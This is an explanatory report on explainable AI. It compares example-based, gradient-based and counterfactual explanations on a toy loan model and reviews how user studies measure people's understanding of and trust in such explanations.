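# How people judge the understandability and trustworthiness of example-based, gradient-based and counterfactual explanations

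## The three kinds of explanation and how they are computed

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes. For example, it might label a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "normal", or a loan application "accept" or "refuse". To build a machine-learning classifier, developers collect cases whose classes they already know, called training data. A learning algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its outputs, until those outputs match the known classes well. The output for a new case is called a prediction. A deep neural network passes the input through many layers of simple units and can have millions of weights, so a person can learn almost nothing from reading them about why the network classified a particular X-ray as pneumonia.

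Three kinds of explanation recur in studies with human judges, each explaining one prediction at a time. An example-based explanation shows one or more real cases, usually from the training data, that the model treats as similar to the case in question. A gradient-based explanation scores every input feature (such as a pixel, a word or an entry on a form) by passing a signal backwards through the network. When these scores are laid over an image as a heatmap, the result is called a saliency map. Gradient-based methods belong to a wider family called attribution methods, which score each feature for its part in the prediction. A counterfactual explanation shows a version of the input, changed as little as possible, for which the model gives a different prediction.

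A model with two inputs is enough to work all three through. Suppose a bank computes

z = income − 1.5·debt − 0.5

with both amounts in tens of thousands of pounds, and accepts when z is above 0. An applicant with income 3 and debt 2 has z = 3 − 3 − 0.5 = −0.5. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts this score into a probability of acceptance of about 0.38, and the bank refuses the loan.

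### Faithfulness and plausibility

The loan model fits on one line, so anyone can check an explanation of it. If a clerk told the applicant that her application was rejected because of her postcode, she might find him convincing, even though the formula doesn't include postcode. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) makes explicit that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was right.

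Some systems are designed to produce plausible explanations. A developer can train a second network on explanations that people wrote, to add a fluent sentence to each of the classifier's predictions. This training does not require the sentence to reflect what the classifier computed. In the worst case that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation beside it, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

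An explanation's usefulness does not show that it is accurate either. They imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words whenever a text model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users who find the highlighted content words more convincing would accept the right predictions more often and make better decisions, even though every heatmap would misrepresent which words the model relied on.

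They conclude from this that people should not judge faithfulness at all. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and need no explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility instead. This argument is strong for deep networks but weaker for something like the loan model, where a person can do the sum. They also think perfect faithfulness is impossible, because an explanation simplifies and so loses something, and they argue for measuring faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. Researchers test faithfulness by computer instead of asking people to rate it, for example by deleting the highest-scored words to see whether the prediction changes.

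### Similar cases from the training data

Two photographs of ships can differ in nearly every pixel, so a search for the most similar raw image would often return a poor match. Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, compare images as the network represents them in one of its late layers, where units tend to respond to parts of objects and not to single edges or patches of colour. Their procedure, which they also apply to text, sound and heart recordings, has four steps:

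1. Feed the new input x through the network and record the activations (the numbers that the units put out) at the last convolutional layer. Call this list A(x).
2. Do the same for every training case t, which gives A(t).
3. Compute the cosine similarity between A(x) and each A(t).
4. Show the training case, or the few training cases, with the highest similarity.

The cosine similarity is

$$\cos(A(x), A(t)) = \frac{\sum_i A_i(x)\,A_i(t)}{\sqrt{\sum_i A_i(x)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i A_i(t)^2}}$$

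The measure equals 1 when the two lists of activations are proportional to each other. It compares the pattern of activity, regardless of its overall strength.

The loan model has no hidden layers, so we use its two inputs in place of activations. Suppose the training data contain an applicant with income 2.8 and debt 2.1, whom the bank refused, and another with income 3.5 and debt 1.8, whom it accepted. The refused applicant is closer to the new one by both cosine similarity (0.998 against 0.994) and straight-line distance (0.22 against 0.54). The explanation is therefore the past case of an applicant with an income of £28,000 and a debt of £21,000 who was refused.

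The new applicant learns from the example that the bank turns down people very much like her, but not whether income or debt led to the rejection. She has to work that out from what the two cases have in common. This is easy when each case consists of two numbers but may not be when the cases are X-rays, where a person can easily settle on a shared feature that the network ignores.

Nearest neighbours are only one kind of example-based explanation. Jeyakumar and colleagues also mention prototypes, which are typical cases chosen to represent the data, and influence functions, which are used to find the training cases that most affected a given prediction. Similar cases and influential cases may differ, so it helps to know which kind a study of "examples" used.

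### Gradients and the heatmaps made from them

The gradient of an output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For the loan model, the gradient of the acceptance probability p is p(1 − p) times the weights, or 0.235 × (1, −1.5) ≈ (0.24, −0.35). An extra £1,000 of income (0.1 of a unit) would therefore raise the probability by about 0.024, and the same amount of extra debt would lower it by about 0.035.

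Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, carried this over to image classifiers. Their starting point was a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight gives the pixel's importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates the score $S_c$ for class c:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

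One backward pass through the network computes w. For a colour image, the brightness of each pixel in the map shows the largest absolute value of w across that pixel's colour channels. A small change to a bright pixel affects the score more than the same change to a dark one. This score is the raw one, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. The probability of "dog" also goes up when the score for "cat" goes down, which the three authors wanted to avoid in a companion technique in the same paper.

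Taking absolute values removes the signs. Such a map would show the loan applicant 0.24 for income and 0.35 for debt, but not that the two affect the model's output in opposite directions.

Raw gradient maps also tend to look noisy, and this is the reason that the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives for going on from them to Grad-CAM. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, had a second complaint: pixel-level maps for different classes come out almost the same. In their photograph of a cat and a dog, one such method highlighted nearly identical pixels for "cat" and for "dog". Grad-CAM therefore works at the last convolutional layer. Each filter in such a layer produces a feature map $A^k$, a coarse grid of numbers for how strongly the filter responds at each place in the image. The method first averages the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over all Z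 cells of a feature map, which gives that map one weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

It then adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets every negative total to zero (the ReLU function):

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The remaining values are the evidence in favour of class c. In two of the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid measured only 14 by 14 cells. The software stretches this grid over the photograph, which produces the soft coloured blobs that many participants in later studies saw. A blob can cover the cat without showing which of the cat's features mattered. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore also multiply the blob by a fine-grained pixel map. They call this combination Guided Grad-CAM, and it picks out details such as the stripes.

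Gradients can also vanish even when an input matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-input function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient explanation would assign the only input no importance. Similarly, for a rich loan applicant with income 13 and debt 2, the acceptance probability is almost 1 and its gradient is almost 0, though her income is clearly what got her the loan.

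Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the flat-function example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the rise in f. The attributions always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

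The drawback is that somebody has to choose a baseline. For images, a black picture is a common choice. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) used the median of 100 randomly drawn training cases for a model of hospital patients. In the loan model, the choice of baseline changes both contributions. Measured from zero income and zero debt, income contributes +3 to the score z and debt contributes −3. Measured from a hypothetical average applicant with income 4 and debt 2, income contributes −1 and debt contributes nothing. Both sets of numbers are correct, but a woman who reads that her debt played no part in the refusal, and does not know that she is being compared with an average applicant, will badly misunderstand her situation.

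Sundararajan and colleagues also argued in 2017 that Integrated Gradients was in certain respects the only method with the right mathematical properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to those uniqueness claims, and proves uniqueness from four other sets of assumptions. Assumptions do not decide every case, as Sundararajan and colleagues recognized. For example, when a function returns the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), and the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because it determines the result, while a rival method from game theory gives each input half. They call a preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective".

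Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, passes a different signal backwards. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted to split the prediction itself into contributions from single pixels. The method starts with the output score and hands it down layer by layer. If $z_{ij}$ is what unit i contributed to unit j when the network made its prediction, then i receives that share of j's relevance R:

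$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

The relevance in each layer adds up to the class score, which *What is relevant in a text document?* describes as a conservation principle. One common variant adds a small number to the denominator to keep the fraction from becoming very large when the contributions nearly cancel. The heatmaps in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* show pixels in red if they are evidence for the class and in blue if they are evidence against it. For the loan score, the rule returns the terms of the formula: +3 for income, −3 for debt, and −0.5 left over for the constant.

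Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different answers for two networks that compute the same function but work differently internally. This is a defect if the explanation is meant to relate the network's output to its input, but arguably not when it is meant to describe one particular network's internal steps.

### Counterfactuals

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed a way to explain a decision without describing the model's internal workings. A counterfactual explanation names the features that would have to differ for the decision to change and gives their new values, holding everything else constant. In the paper's example, a bank refused a loan to an applicant who earned £30,000 but would have accepted the same person at £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible, giving what the paper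 calls, using a phrase from philosophy, the "closest possible world" in which the decision is different.

To find one, the computer keeps the model's weights fixed and searches over inputs. With f as the model, y′ as the wanted output and d as a measure of distance, it solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The squared term penalises inputs whose output is far from the target y′, and d penalises inputs that are far from the original. The program raises λ step by step until the model's output is close enough to y′. It also repeats the search from several random starting points, because a search can get stuck in a local minimum, and the different results can serve as alternative counterfactuals.

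The loan example can be solved directly, without a search. The shortest straight line from (3, 2) to the boundary z = 0 ends at about (3.15, 1.77), so income rises by 0.15 and debt falls by 0.23. If she earned about £1,500 more and owed about £2,300 less, she would be exactly on the boundary, and any further increase in income or reduction in debt would get her the loan.

Which change is shortest depends on how distance is measured. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes, the shortest change is to cut debt alone by 0.33, because a unit of debt moves the score by 1.5 and a unit of income by only 1. If incomes vary twice as widely as debts among applicants, and the distance measure accounts for that, raising income by 0.5 becomes the smaller change. The choice of units also matters, even though it doesn't affect the bank's decisions. If debt is recorded in thousands of pounds instead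 of tens of thousands, the shortest change by straight-line distance becomes roughly £4,900 more income and £73 less debt. The debt gradient also shrinks from −0.35 to −0.035, so debt would go from being the brighter feature on a saliency map to the dimmer one.

Wachter and colleagues used real data to train a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They then asked what would have to differ for a student to get the average predicted grade, which is 0 on their scale. One student had a predicted grade of 0.54, well above average.

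| | Earlier grade average | Entrance exam |
|---|---|---|
| The student's actual record | 3.7 | 48.0 |
| Counterfactual, plain squared distance | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Counterfactual, each feature scaled by its standard deviation | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Counterfactual, absolute changes scaled by each feature's typical spread | 3.7 | 32.4 |

A grade average of −1.6 does not exist. The version in the last row, which the paper recommends, tends to leave most features unchanged and is quick to understand. For example, it tells one student that with an exam score of 32.4, the predicted grade would have been average. For the two black students among the five shown, the counterfactual also changed the student's race to white, which revealed that the network relied on race. The paper warns that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race played no part, since it includes only some of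 the facts on which the decision depended.

The method treats features as if each could change independently, but in practice a debt often shrinks only because an income grew. The nearest change may also be one that a person cannot make. For both reasons, they suggest giving people several different counterfactuals, not just the closest one.

The search goes wrong in a different way with photographs and scans. Changing very many pixels by amounts too small to see can flip a network's prediction. Computer security researchers call such images adversarial examples. They satisfy the formula for a counterfactual but are useless as explanations. Wachter and colleagues conclude that the altered input must look like something from a possible world as well as lie close to the original, and in 2017 they thought counterfactuals for images would have to wait for more research.

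Generative networks, which produce new images, offered a way to do it. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, trained a pair of image generators on chest X-rays, one to turn healthy lungs into lungs with pneumonia and the other to turn them back. Four pressures shape the training:

- Two further networks, the discriminators, try to tell generated X-rays from real ones, which pushes the generators towards realistic images.
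- An image that has gone through both generators should come back as it was. This discourages needless changes.
- An image that already belongs to the target class should pass through unaltered.
- The classifier under explanation must assign the edited image to the other class.

The last of these is their addition, and it makes the edited picture an explanation of the classifier. It raised the share of edited X-rays that changed the classifier's prediction from 37.8 to 94.7 per cent. With it, the prediction changed for 99.8 per cent of edited healthy lungs and 87.2 per cent of edited diseased lungs.

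These images change more than is needed to flip the classifier's prediction. Mertes and colleagues trained for near-certainty in the other class, although a probability just over one half would have been enough, because they wanted changes that a lay person could see. Requiring the images to look realistic also tends to make the changes larger. A generator that has learned how pneumonia looks in general may well add signs that this classifier never uses, and a viewer cannot tell these from the signs that affect the prediction. The edited image can therefore be more plausible but less faithful to the classifier.

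### LIME, SHAP and rules

Studies often include three other methods for comparison. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the model's predictions for them, and fits a simple linear model whose large coefficients mark the important features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which gives each feature its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. This value is the average change in the output when the feature is added, taken over every order in which the features could be added. Anchors, a rule-based method, finds conditions that are enough to keep the prediction the same almost regardless of the remaining features.

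For the loan, LIME would roughly recover the gradient, with some variation depending on the random copies it draws. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this source of uncertainty. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that for a linear model, SHAP reduces to the weight times the feature's difference from the average. With the average applicant assumed earlier, that gives −1 for income and 0 for debt. A rule might be "refuse if income is at most 3.2 and debt is at least 1.9".

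### What each explanation is good for

All of these describe the same refusal by the same model, and none of them is wrong.

| Explanation | Output for the applicant | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest training case | Income 2.8, debt 2.1, refused | Which earlier case is most like this one? |
| Gradient | Income +0.24, debt −0.35 | How would a small change in each feature move the probability? |
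| Integrated Gradients from the average applicant, or SHAP | Income −1, debt 0 | Why is this score lower than the average applicant's? |
| Counterfactual | Income +0.15, debt −0.23 | What is the least that would have to be different? |
| Rule | Income at most 3.2 and debt at least 1.9: refuse | Who else would get the same answer? |

Which explanation is best depends on its purpose. The counterfactual is most useful to an applicant who plans to try again next year. A bank employee who suspects that the model has never seen people like the applicant would do better with the nearest cases, because a poor match would support that suspicion. A developer who wants to know whether the model relies on the wrong feature needs attributions, ideally for many applicants.

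In this toy model, the gradient and the counterfactual point in the same direction, and the counterfactual also gives the distance to the decision boundary. The directions match because the score is linear and distance is measured in a straight line. In a deep network they can differ, since the gradient describes the score only near the input and the boundary may be much farther away.

Explanations of the same kind can answer different questions. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", and both from "Why dog?". Fur texture may separate two breeds but be irrelevant to telling a dog from a cat. Most saliency methods address only questions about a single class, such as "Why husky?", so a viewer comparing two classes can misread a map that answers the single-class question faithfully. Mertes and colleagues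 similarly contrast heatmaps, which mark where a change to an X-ray would matter, with counterfactual images, which show how the lung would have to look for the classification to change.

### Where the categories blur

Authors disagree about what belongs in which category. Some reviews class counterfactuals as example-based explanations, because a counterfactual is also a case that one can look at. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines the counterfactual as the nearest training case with a different label, which guarantees that it is realistic. By that definition, the applicant's counterfactual is the accepted customer with income 3.5 and debt 1.8. To match that customer, she would have to earn £5,000 more and owe £2,000 less, which is much more than she needs to cross the decision boundary. Another author might present the same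 customer as a contrasting example.

Brown and colleagues create counterfactuals for hospital patients by replacing as few features as possible, such as heart rate or blood pressure, with values from real training cases. Each value comes from a real patient, but the combination may not match any real patient.

The gradient-based category is also loosely defined. SHAP in its general form needs only the model's outputs, and Jeyakumar and colleagues list it among the methods that treat the model as a black box. For images, sound and heart recordings, however, they computed it with GradientExplainer, which uses gradients. Brown and colleagues describe all their explanations as suitable for any type of model, but Integrated Gradients needs a gradient, so it doesn't work on a random forest. Mertes and colleagues call the output of LIME a saliency map, although LIME doesn't use gradients. These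 labels don't reliably indicate what participants saw, so two studies can report opposite results for "counterfactuals" or "saliency maps" without contradicting each other.

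## How studies measure understandability and trust

To find out which explanation of the refused loan is clearer, a researcher can show people two of them and ask which they prefer. This is quick, but it only produces a ranking. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), who surveyed 97 papers with user studies in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, pointed out that one explanation always ranks first, even if none of them helps anyone. The result also depends on what the favoured method is compared with. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found evaluations in which the rival explanation contained grammatical errors or faulty logic.

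Studies can ask participants to rate their agreement with a single statement, such as "I understand this decision algorithm" or "I trust the system's recommendation". Someone who agrees with the second statement might mean that the system is competent, that it is safe, or that they would act on its recommendation. Rong and colleagues advise against using a single statement because one rating can't distinguish between these meanings.

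### Questionnaires for satisfaction and trust

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) offers two longer questionnaires. One, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, has eight statements, which participants rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The first is "From the explanation, I understand how the [tool] works". Others concern whether the explanation is detailed enough, seems complete, serves the user's goals and helps the user judge when to trust the tool. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand, so a high score is evidence only of perceived understanding.

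The evidence for the scale is mixed. Answers to its items are closely correlated (Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this, was 0.86). At a meeting of explainability researchers, 35 people judged whether each item was essential to measuring satisfaction. Average agreement in the reported groups ranged from 0.43 to 0.60, where possible values run from −1 to 1 and the minimum in the guideline the paper cites is 0.50.

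They also checked whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones. Eight students and junior researchers rated explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone navigation. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. Eight raters is a very small sample. Eight five-point items also allow at most 40 points, so they presumably used a different version of the scale. One of the bad explanations says, simply but falsely, that the computer looks up where past hurricanes went from the same starting point. Someone who knows nothing about forecasting might well find this more satisfying than the true explanation, which involves air pressure and winds in thousands of small regions.

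Hoffman and colleagues' Trust Scale also has eight items. One includes the sentence "I can count on it to be correct all the time", and agreeing with it raises the trust score even though no real classifier is always correct. Hoffman and colleagues intend the scale for people with considerable experience of the system, not for use straight after a first explanation. They also recommend repeating it during a session, because trust changes as people see the system succeed and fail. They inferred the scale's reliability from its overlap with older questionnaires and did not test it.

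One of these older questionnaires is the trust scale that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. Participants use a seven-point scale to rate twelve statements, including "The system is deceptive", "I am wary of the system" and "The system is dependable". Hoffman and colleagues call it one of the most widely used and highly reliable scales, but complain that the first four items all seem to cover the same thing and that it is unclear what "integrity" means for a machine. But according to HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of questionnaires for research on people and robots, the developers of what appears to be the same scale reported neither a measure of reliability nor a test of validity. They tested single words and did not report how they turned them into statements.

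Körber based his 2019 trust questionnaire on a theory with six dimensions. He started with 57 candidate items and removed some after an online study. According to HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), he reported reliability and validity but did not test the factor structure (whether the items group together as the theory says), and he added two items after the analysis.

Both questionnaires are called "Trust in Automation", so the name alone doesn't show which one a study used. Researchers also reword the items. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) describes a study that used a German version with eleven items, adapted to the experiment. A technical error removed one item, which the paper gives as "The explanation provides security". The corresponding statement in Jian's questionnaire is about the system. If the other items were changed in the same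 way, participants rated their trust in the explanations, not in the model.

### Three things "understandable" can mean

Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant that she would have got the loan with slightly over £1,500 more income and £2,300 less debt. She understands the sentence and may feel she understands how the bank decides, but she may not be able to predict its answer to her brother's application. Rong and colleagues distinguish these as understanding of the explanation, subjective understanding of the model and objective understanding of the model. This report calls the last two perceived and tested understanding, and they often differ.

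Researchers have devised many tasks for testing understanding. Applied to the loan model, the common ones look like this:

| Task | Question for the participant | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Income £20,000, debt £5,000: does the model accept? | Yes |
| Relative simulation | Who scores higher: income £40,000 with debt £20,000, or income £30,000 with debt £10,000? | The second applicant |
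| Manipulation | Income £30,000, debt £20,000: what income would get her the loan? | Anything above £35,000 |
| Feature importance | Does the model use the postcode? | No |
| Marginal effect | Does more debt raise or lower the probability of acceptance? | Lower it |
| Failure prediction | Which of the model's decisions are mistakes? | Depends on who would in fact repay |

The choice of task can favour one kind of explanation. Seeing counterfactuals is almost practice for the manipulation task, and the sign of a gradient shows the direction of the marginal effect. Similar cases help most directly with forward simulation. Rong and colleagues cite a study in which a manipulation task revealed differences between explanations that forward simulation did not.

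People can also answer correctly without having learned anything from the explanation. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, asked 127 volunteers to predict whether a simulated app would judge a person to be over the alcohol limit for driving. The app used the amount drunk, the duration of drinking, body weight, gender and whether the stomach was full. In a training phase, participants guessed each decision and then saw the correct answer with a counterfactual ("if John had drunk 3 units instead of 5 units..."), a causal explanation ("because he drank 5 units") or, in the control group, a description of only the outcome. In a test phase, they predicted the app's decisions for new people without explanations or feedback.

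Most adults know before they open such an app that five drinks are worse than three, so a score of 75 per cent, for example, would mean little without the control group's score for comparison. Removing the explanations during the test also matters, because an explanation on the screen can give away the prediction the participant is supposed to work out. In any prediction task, Hoffman and colleagues would also ask participants how confident they are and why they expect that output. Participants' reasons can show that a correct answer came from a misunderstanding of the model.

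### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

According to Hoffman and colleagues, a minimal trust questionnaire has two questions: whether the user trusts the machine's outputs and whether she would follow its advice. Both measure stated trust, since a user who says she would follow advice may not do so. To measure reliance, researchers usually count how often participants' decisions agree with the model's, but participants can agree with the model without relying on it. For example, a radiologist who diagnoses pneumonia after the model does may have relied on the model or seen the pneumonia herself. Recording her own diagnosis before she sees the model's would help distinguish the two.

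Neither high stated trust nor high reliance is necessarily good. A person acts appropriately by accepting a right prediction or rejecting a wrong one. For example, suppose three people use a model that is right on 70 of 100 cases. Anna accepts all 100 predictions. Beth accepts 65 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones. Carl accepts 70 at random, on average 49 right and 21 wrong.

| User | Right predictions accepted (of 70) | Wrong predictions accepted (of 30) | Predictions accepted | Appropriate actions |
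|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70 | 30 | 100 | 70 |
| Beth | 65 | 5 | 70 | 90 |
| Carl | 49 | 21 | 70 | 58 |

Beth knows she can't always rely on the model, so she trusts it less than Anna does and would probably report less trust on a questionnaire. But she makes far better use of it. If an explanation turned a user like Anna into one like Beth, a study that measured only trust or agreement would count the explanation as a failure.

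Carl's case shows that the overall acceptance rate is not enough either. His rate matches the model's accuracy exactly, yet he does worse than Anna because he does not know which predictions are wrong. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022) write in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* that users should accept every prediction only if the model is always right, and should not trust a model more than its accuracy warrants. They therefore want researchers to compare explanation methods by appropriate trust, which depends on whether users can tell correct predictions from wrong ones. In fifteen earlier surveys, they found no agreed threshold for how much appropriate trust is enough.

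The total of 90 also doesn't distinguish between two kinds of mistake. Beth accepts 5 wrong predictions (overtrust) and rejects 5 right ones (undertrust). If the model screens for cancer, these mistakes may have very different consequences, so a study should report both numbers.

### How the design of a study affects its result

#### The share of wrong predictions

Who does better, Anna or Beth, depends on how many of the model's mistakes the researcher includes. Beth accepts about 93 per cent of right predictions and rejects about 83 per cent of wrong ones. Suppose that she keeps to these rates in other samples:

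| Sample of 100 cases | Anna's appropriate actions | Beth's appropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 right, 50 wrong | 50 | 88 |
| 70 right, 30 wrong | 70 | 90 |
| 95 right, 5 wrong | 95 | 92 |

When a study includes few wrong predictions, participants can score well by accepting every prediction. Including equal numbers of right and wrong predictions makes it much easier to see whether participants can tell them apart, but it also makes the model look less accurate than it is, and participants who notice may start to reject more of its predictions. Both kinds of sample are acceptable, but one with very few errors provides hardly any evidence about overtrust.

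A model's errors also affect how people rate its explanations. If a heatmap shows that a pneumonia classifier relies on the edge of the X-ray, a participant may rate the heatmap poorly because she dislikes the classifier. Rong and colleagues warn of this and cite work in which the model's accuracy influenced trust more than the explanation's faithfulness did.

#### One explanation type per person, or all of them

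In slightly over 55 per cent of the studies that Rong and colleagues surveyed, each participant saw only one condition (a between-subjects design). In about 30 per cent, each participant saw every condition (a within-subjects design), and about 15 per cent mixed the two. Participants who see every type of explanation can compare them, and fewer participants are needed because each serves as their own control. This is a great help in studies with clinicians. One surveyed study had fourteen medical professionals and another had five radiologists, whereas between-subjects studies of people without special expertise averaged around 350 participants.

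Comparing explanations directly draws attention to differences that a person who sees only one type might never notice. In one of the survey's studies, on perceived fairness, explanations made a significant difference within subjects but not between subjects. If a bank will show its customers only one kind of explanation, the between-subjects result is closer to what they will experience.

#### A group without explanations

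A control group shows whether an explanation adds anything to the prediction alone. Rong and colleagues found that, in such comparisons, explanations mostly raised perceived understanding but had mixed effects on tested understanding. For trust, about half the papers found a benefit over no explanation or a randomly generated one, and the other half could not confirm it. Without a control group, many of the studies that did not confirm a benefit could still have named one explanation as the best.

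#### Real or hand-made explanations

Researchers can show participants the output of an explanation method or explanations they wrote themselves. Warren and colleagues simulated their app with a standard formula for blood alcohol, so they knew exactly how it reached each decision. This is a sensible way to study how people respond to counterfactuals themselves. It doesn't show developers whether people will understand the counterfactuals that a search algorithm finds for a neural network, which may include values like the grade average of −1.6 in Wachter and colleagues' law-school example.

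Real explanation output may not be faithful to the model, and most of the user studies that Rong and colleagues reviewed had not thoroughly checked this beforehand. Participants in such a study who say that an explanation helped them understand the model may therefore believe something false about it.

#### Order effects

If all participants see heatmaps first and examples second, their results for examples may be better because they have practiced the task, or worse because they are tired or bored. Randomizing the order spreads these effects across the conditions. A Latin square spreads them more evenly by putting each explanation type in each position equally often.

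The order in which participants see the model's successes and failures also matters. In one study that Rong and colleagues describe, participants who saw the system's weaknesses first later used its explanations less. The order of the questions matters too. In another study they describe, people rated their own understanding lower after they had to apply it. A satisfaction questionnaire can therefore give a higher score before a prediction test than after it, even with the same people and explanations.

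#### Repeated answers from one person

Twenty participants who each judge 50 cases produce 1,000 answers, but not 1,000 independent ones. A generous rater is generous all afternoon. If each person gives m answers and any two answers by the same person have a correlation of ρ, then N answers carry about as much information about the average rating as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, the 1,000 answers are worth 1,000/10.8, or about 93. A researcher who treats them as 1,000 will understate the uncertainty of the average and may report an effect that is only noise. Repeated-measures tests and multilevel models, which Rong and colleagues list among the tools in use, take account of who gave which answer.

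### How often researchers test explanations on people

Suh and colleagues report in their title that fewer than 1 per cent of explainability papers include human tests. They searched Scopus, a large database of publications, and found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. A narrower search left 253 papers, and three people read each of them. Sixteen were off topic and 109 had no human evaluation. The remaining 128 are 0.7 per cent of the 18,254.

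That figure is almost certainly too low. The narrower search required a word like "human" or "user" shortly before one like "evaluation", "test", "feedback" or "interview", so it would miss a paper that used only phrases like "user study" or "200 participants". Rong and colleagues, who did search for those terms, found 97 papers with human evaluations in five years of just nine conferences, and the entire literature of a decade is very unlikely to contain only 31 more. Suh and colleagues note that even if their count were ten times too low, the share would be only 7 per cent.

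Reviewers who read every paper found higher rates of user evaluation. Suh and colleagues cite a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences. One in five evaluated its method with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. Warren and colleagues cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, in which 21 per cent included any user test and about 7 per cent tested the specific properties supposed to make the proposed method better. For papers that propose explanation methods, about one in five is a better estimate than one in 140.

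The existing tests vary a good deal in quality. Of the 128 papers Suh and colleagues counted, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many used students to test tools meant for doctors, pilots or security analysts. In many papers, the evaluation was essentially a question like "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?"

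## Studies in which people choose between explanations shown side by side

Jeyakumar and colleagues recruited 455 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and asked them which of two explanations of the same prediction was better. They kept 4,970 answers after screening. Participants strongly preferred explanations that showed similar training examples for images, sound and heart recordings, but preferred LIME for text.

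The researchers trained a neural network and ran a separate study for each kind of data. The networks classified small photographs into ten classes of object, tweets as positive or negative, recordings as one of ten spoken words, and heartbeats into five types. Their F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms, ranged from 83.5 to 90.2 per cent.

In each question, Jeyakumar and colleagues showed participants an input, the network's prediction and a random pair of explanations, and participants picked the explanation they thought was better. The study compared six methods: similar examples, LIME, SHAP, Anchors, plain saliency maps and Grad-CAM++, a version of Grad-CAM that produces more compact heatmaps. The researchers adapted the heatmaps to sound and heart recordings by treating each recording as an image one pixel high. For sound, participants watched a video of a bar moving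 along the waveform as the clip played. The researchers left out LIME and Anchors for recordings and the heatmaps for text, because these were hard to adapt and a poor adaptation would have made the methods look worse than they are.

The researchers discarded answers from anyone who finished faster than a person could read the questions or got a fifth of the check questions wrong. The check questions asked whether the participant agreed with the network's prediction. Few lay people can read a heart trace, so the heart-trace study gave participants the correct label and asked only whether the prediction matched it.

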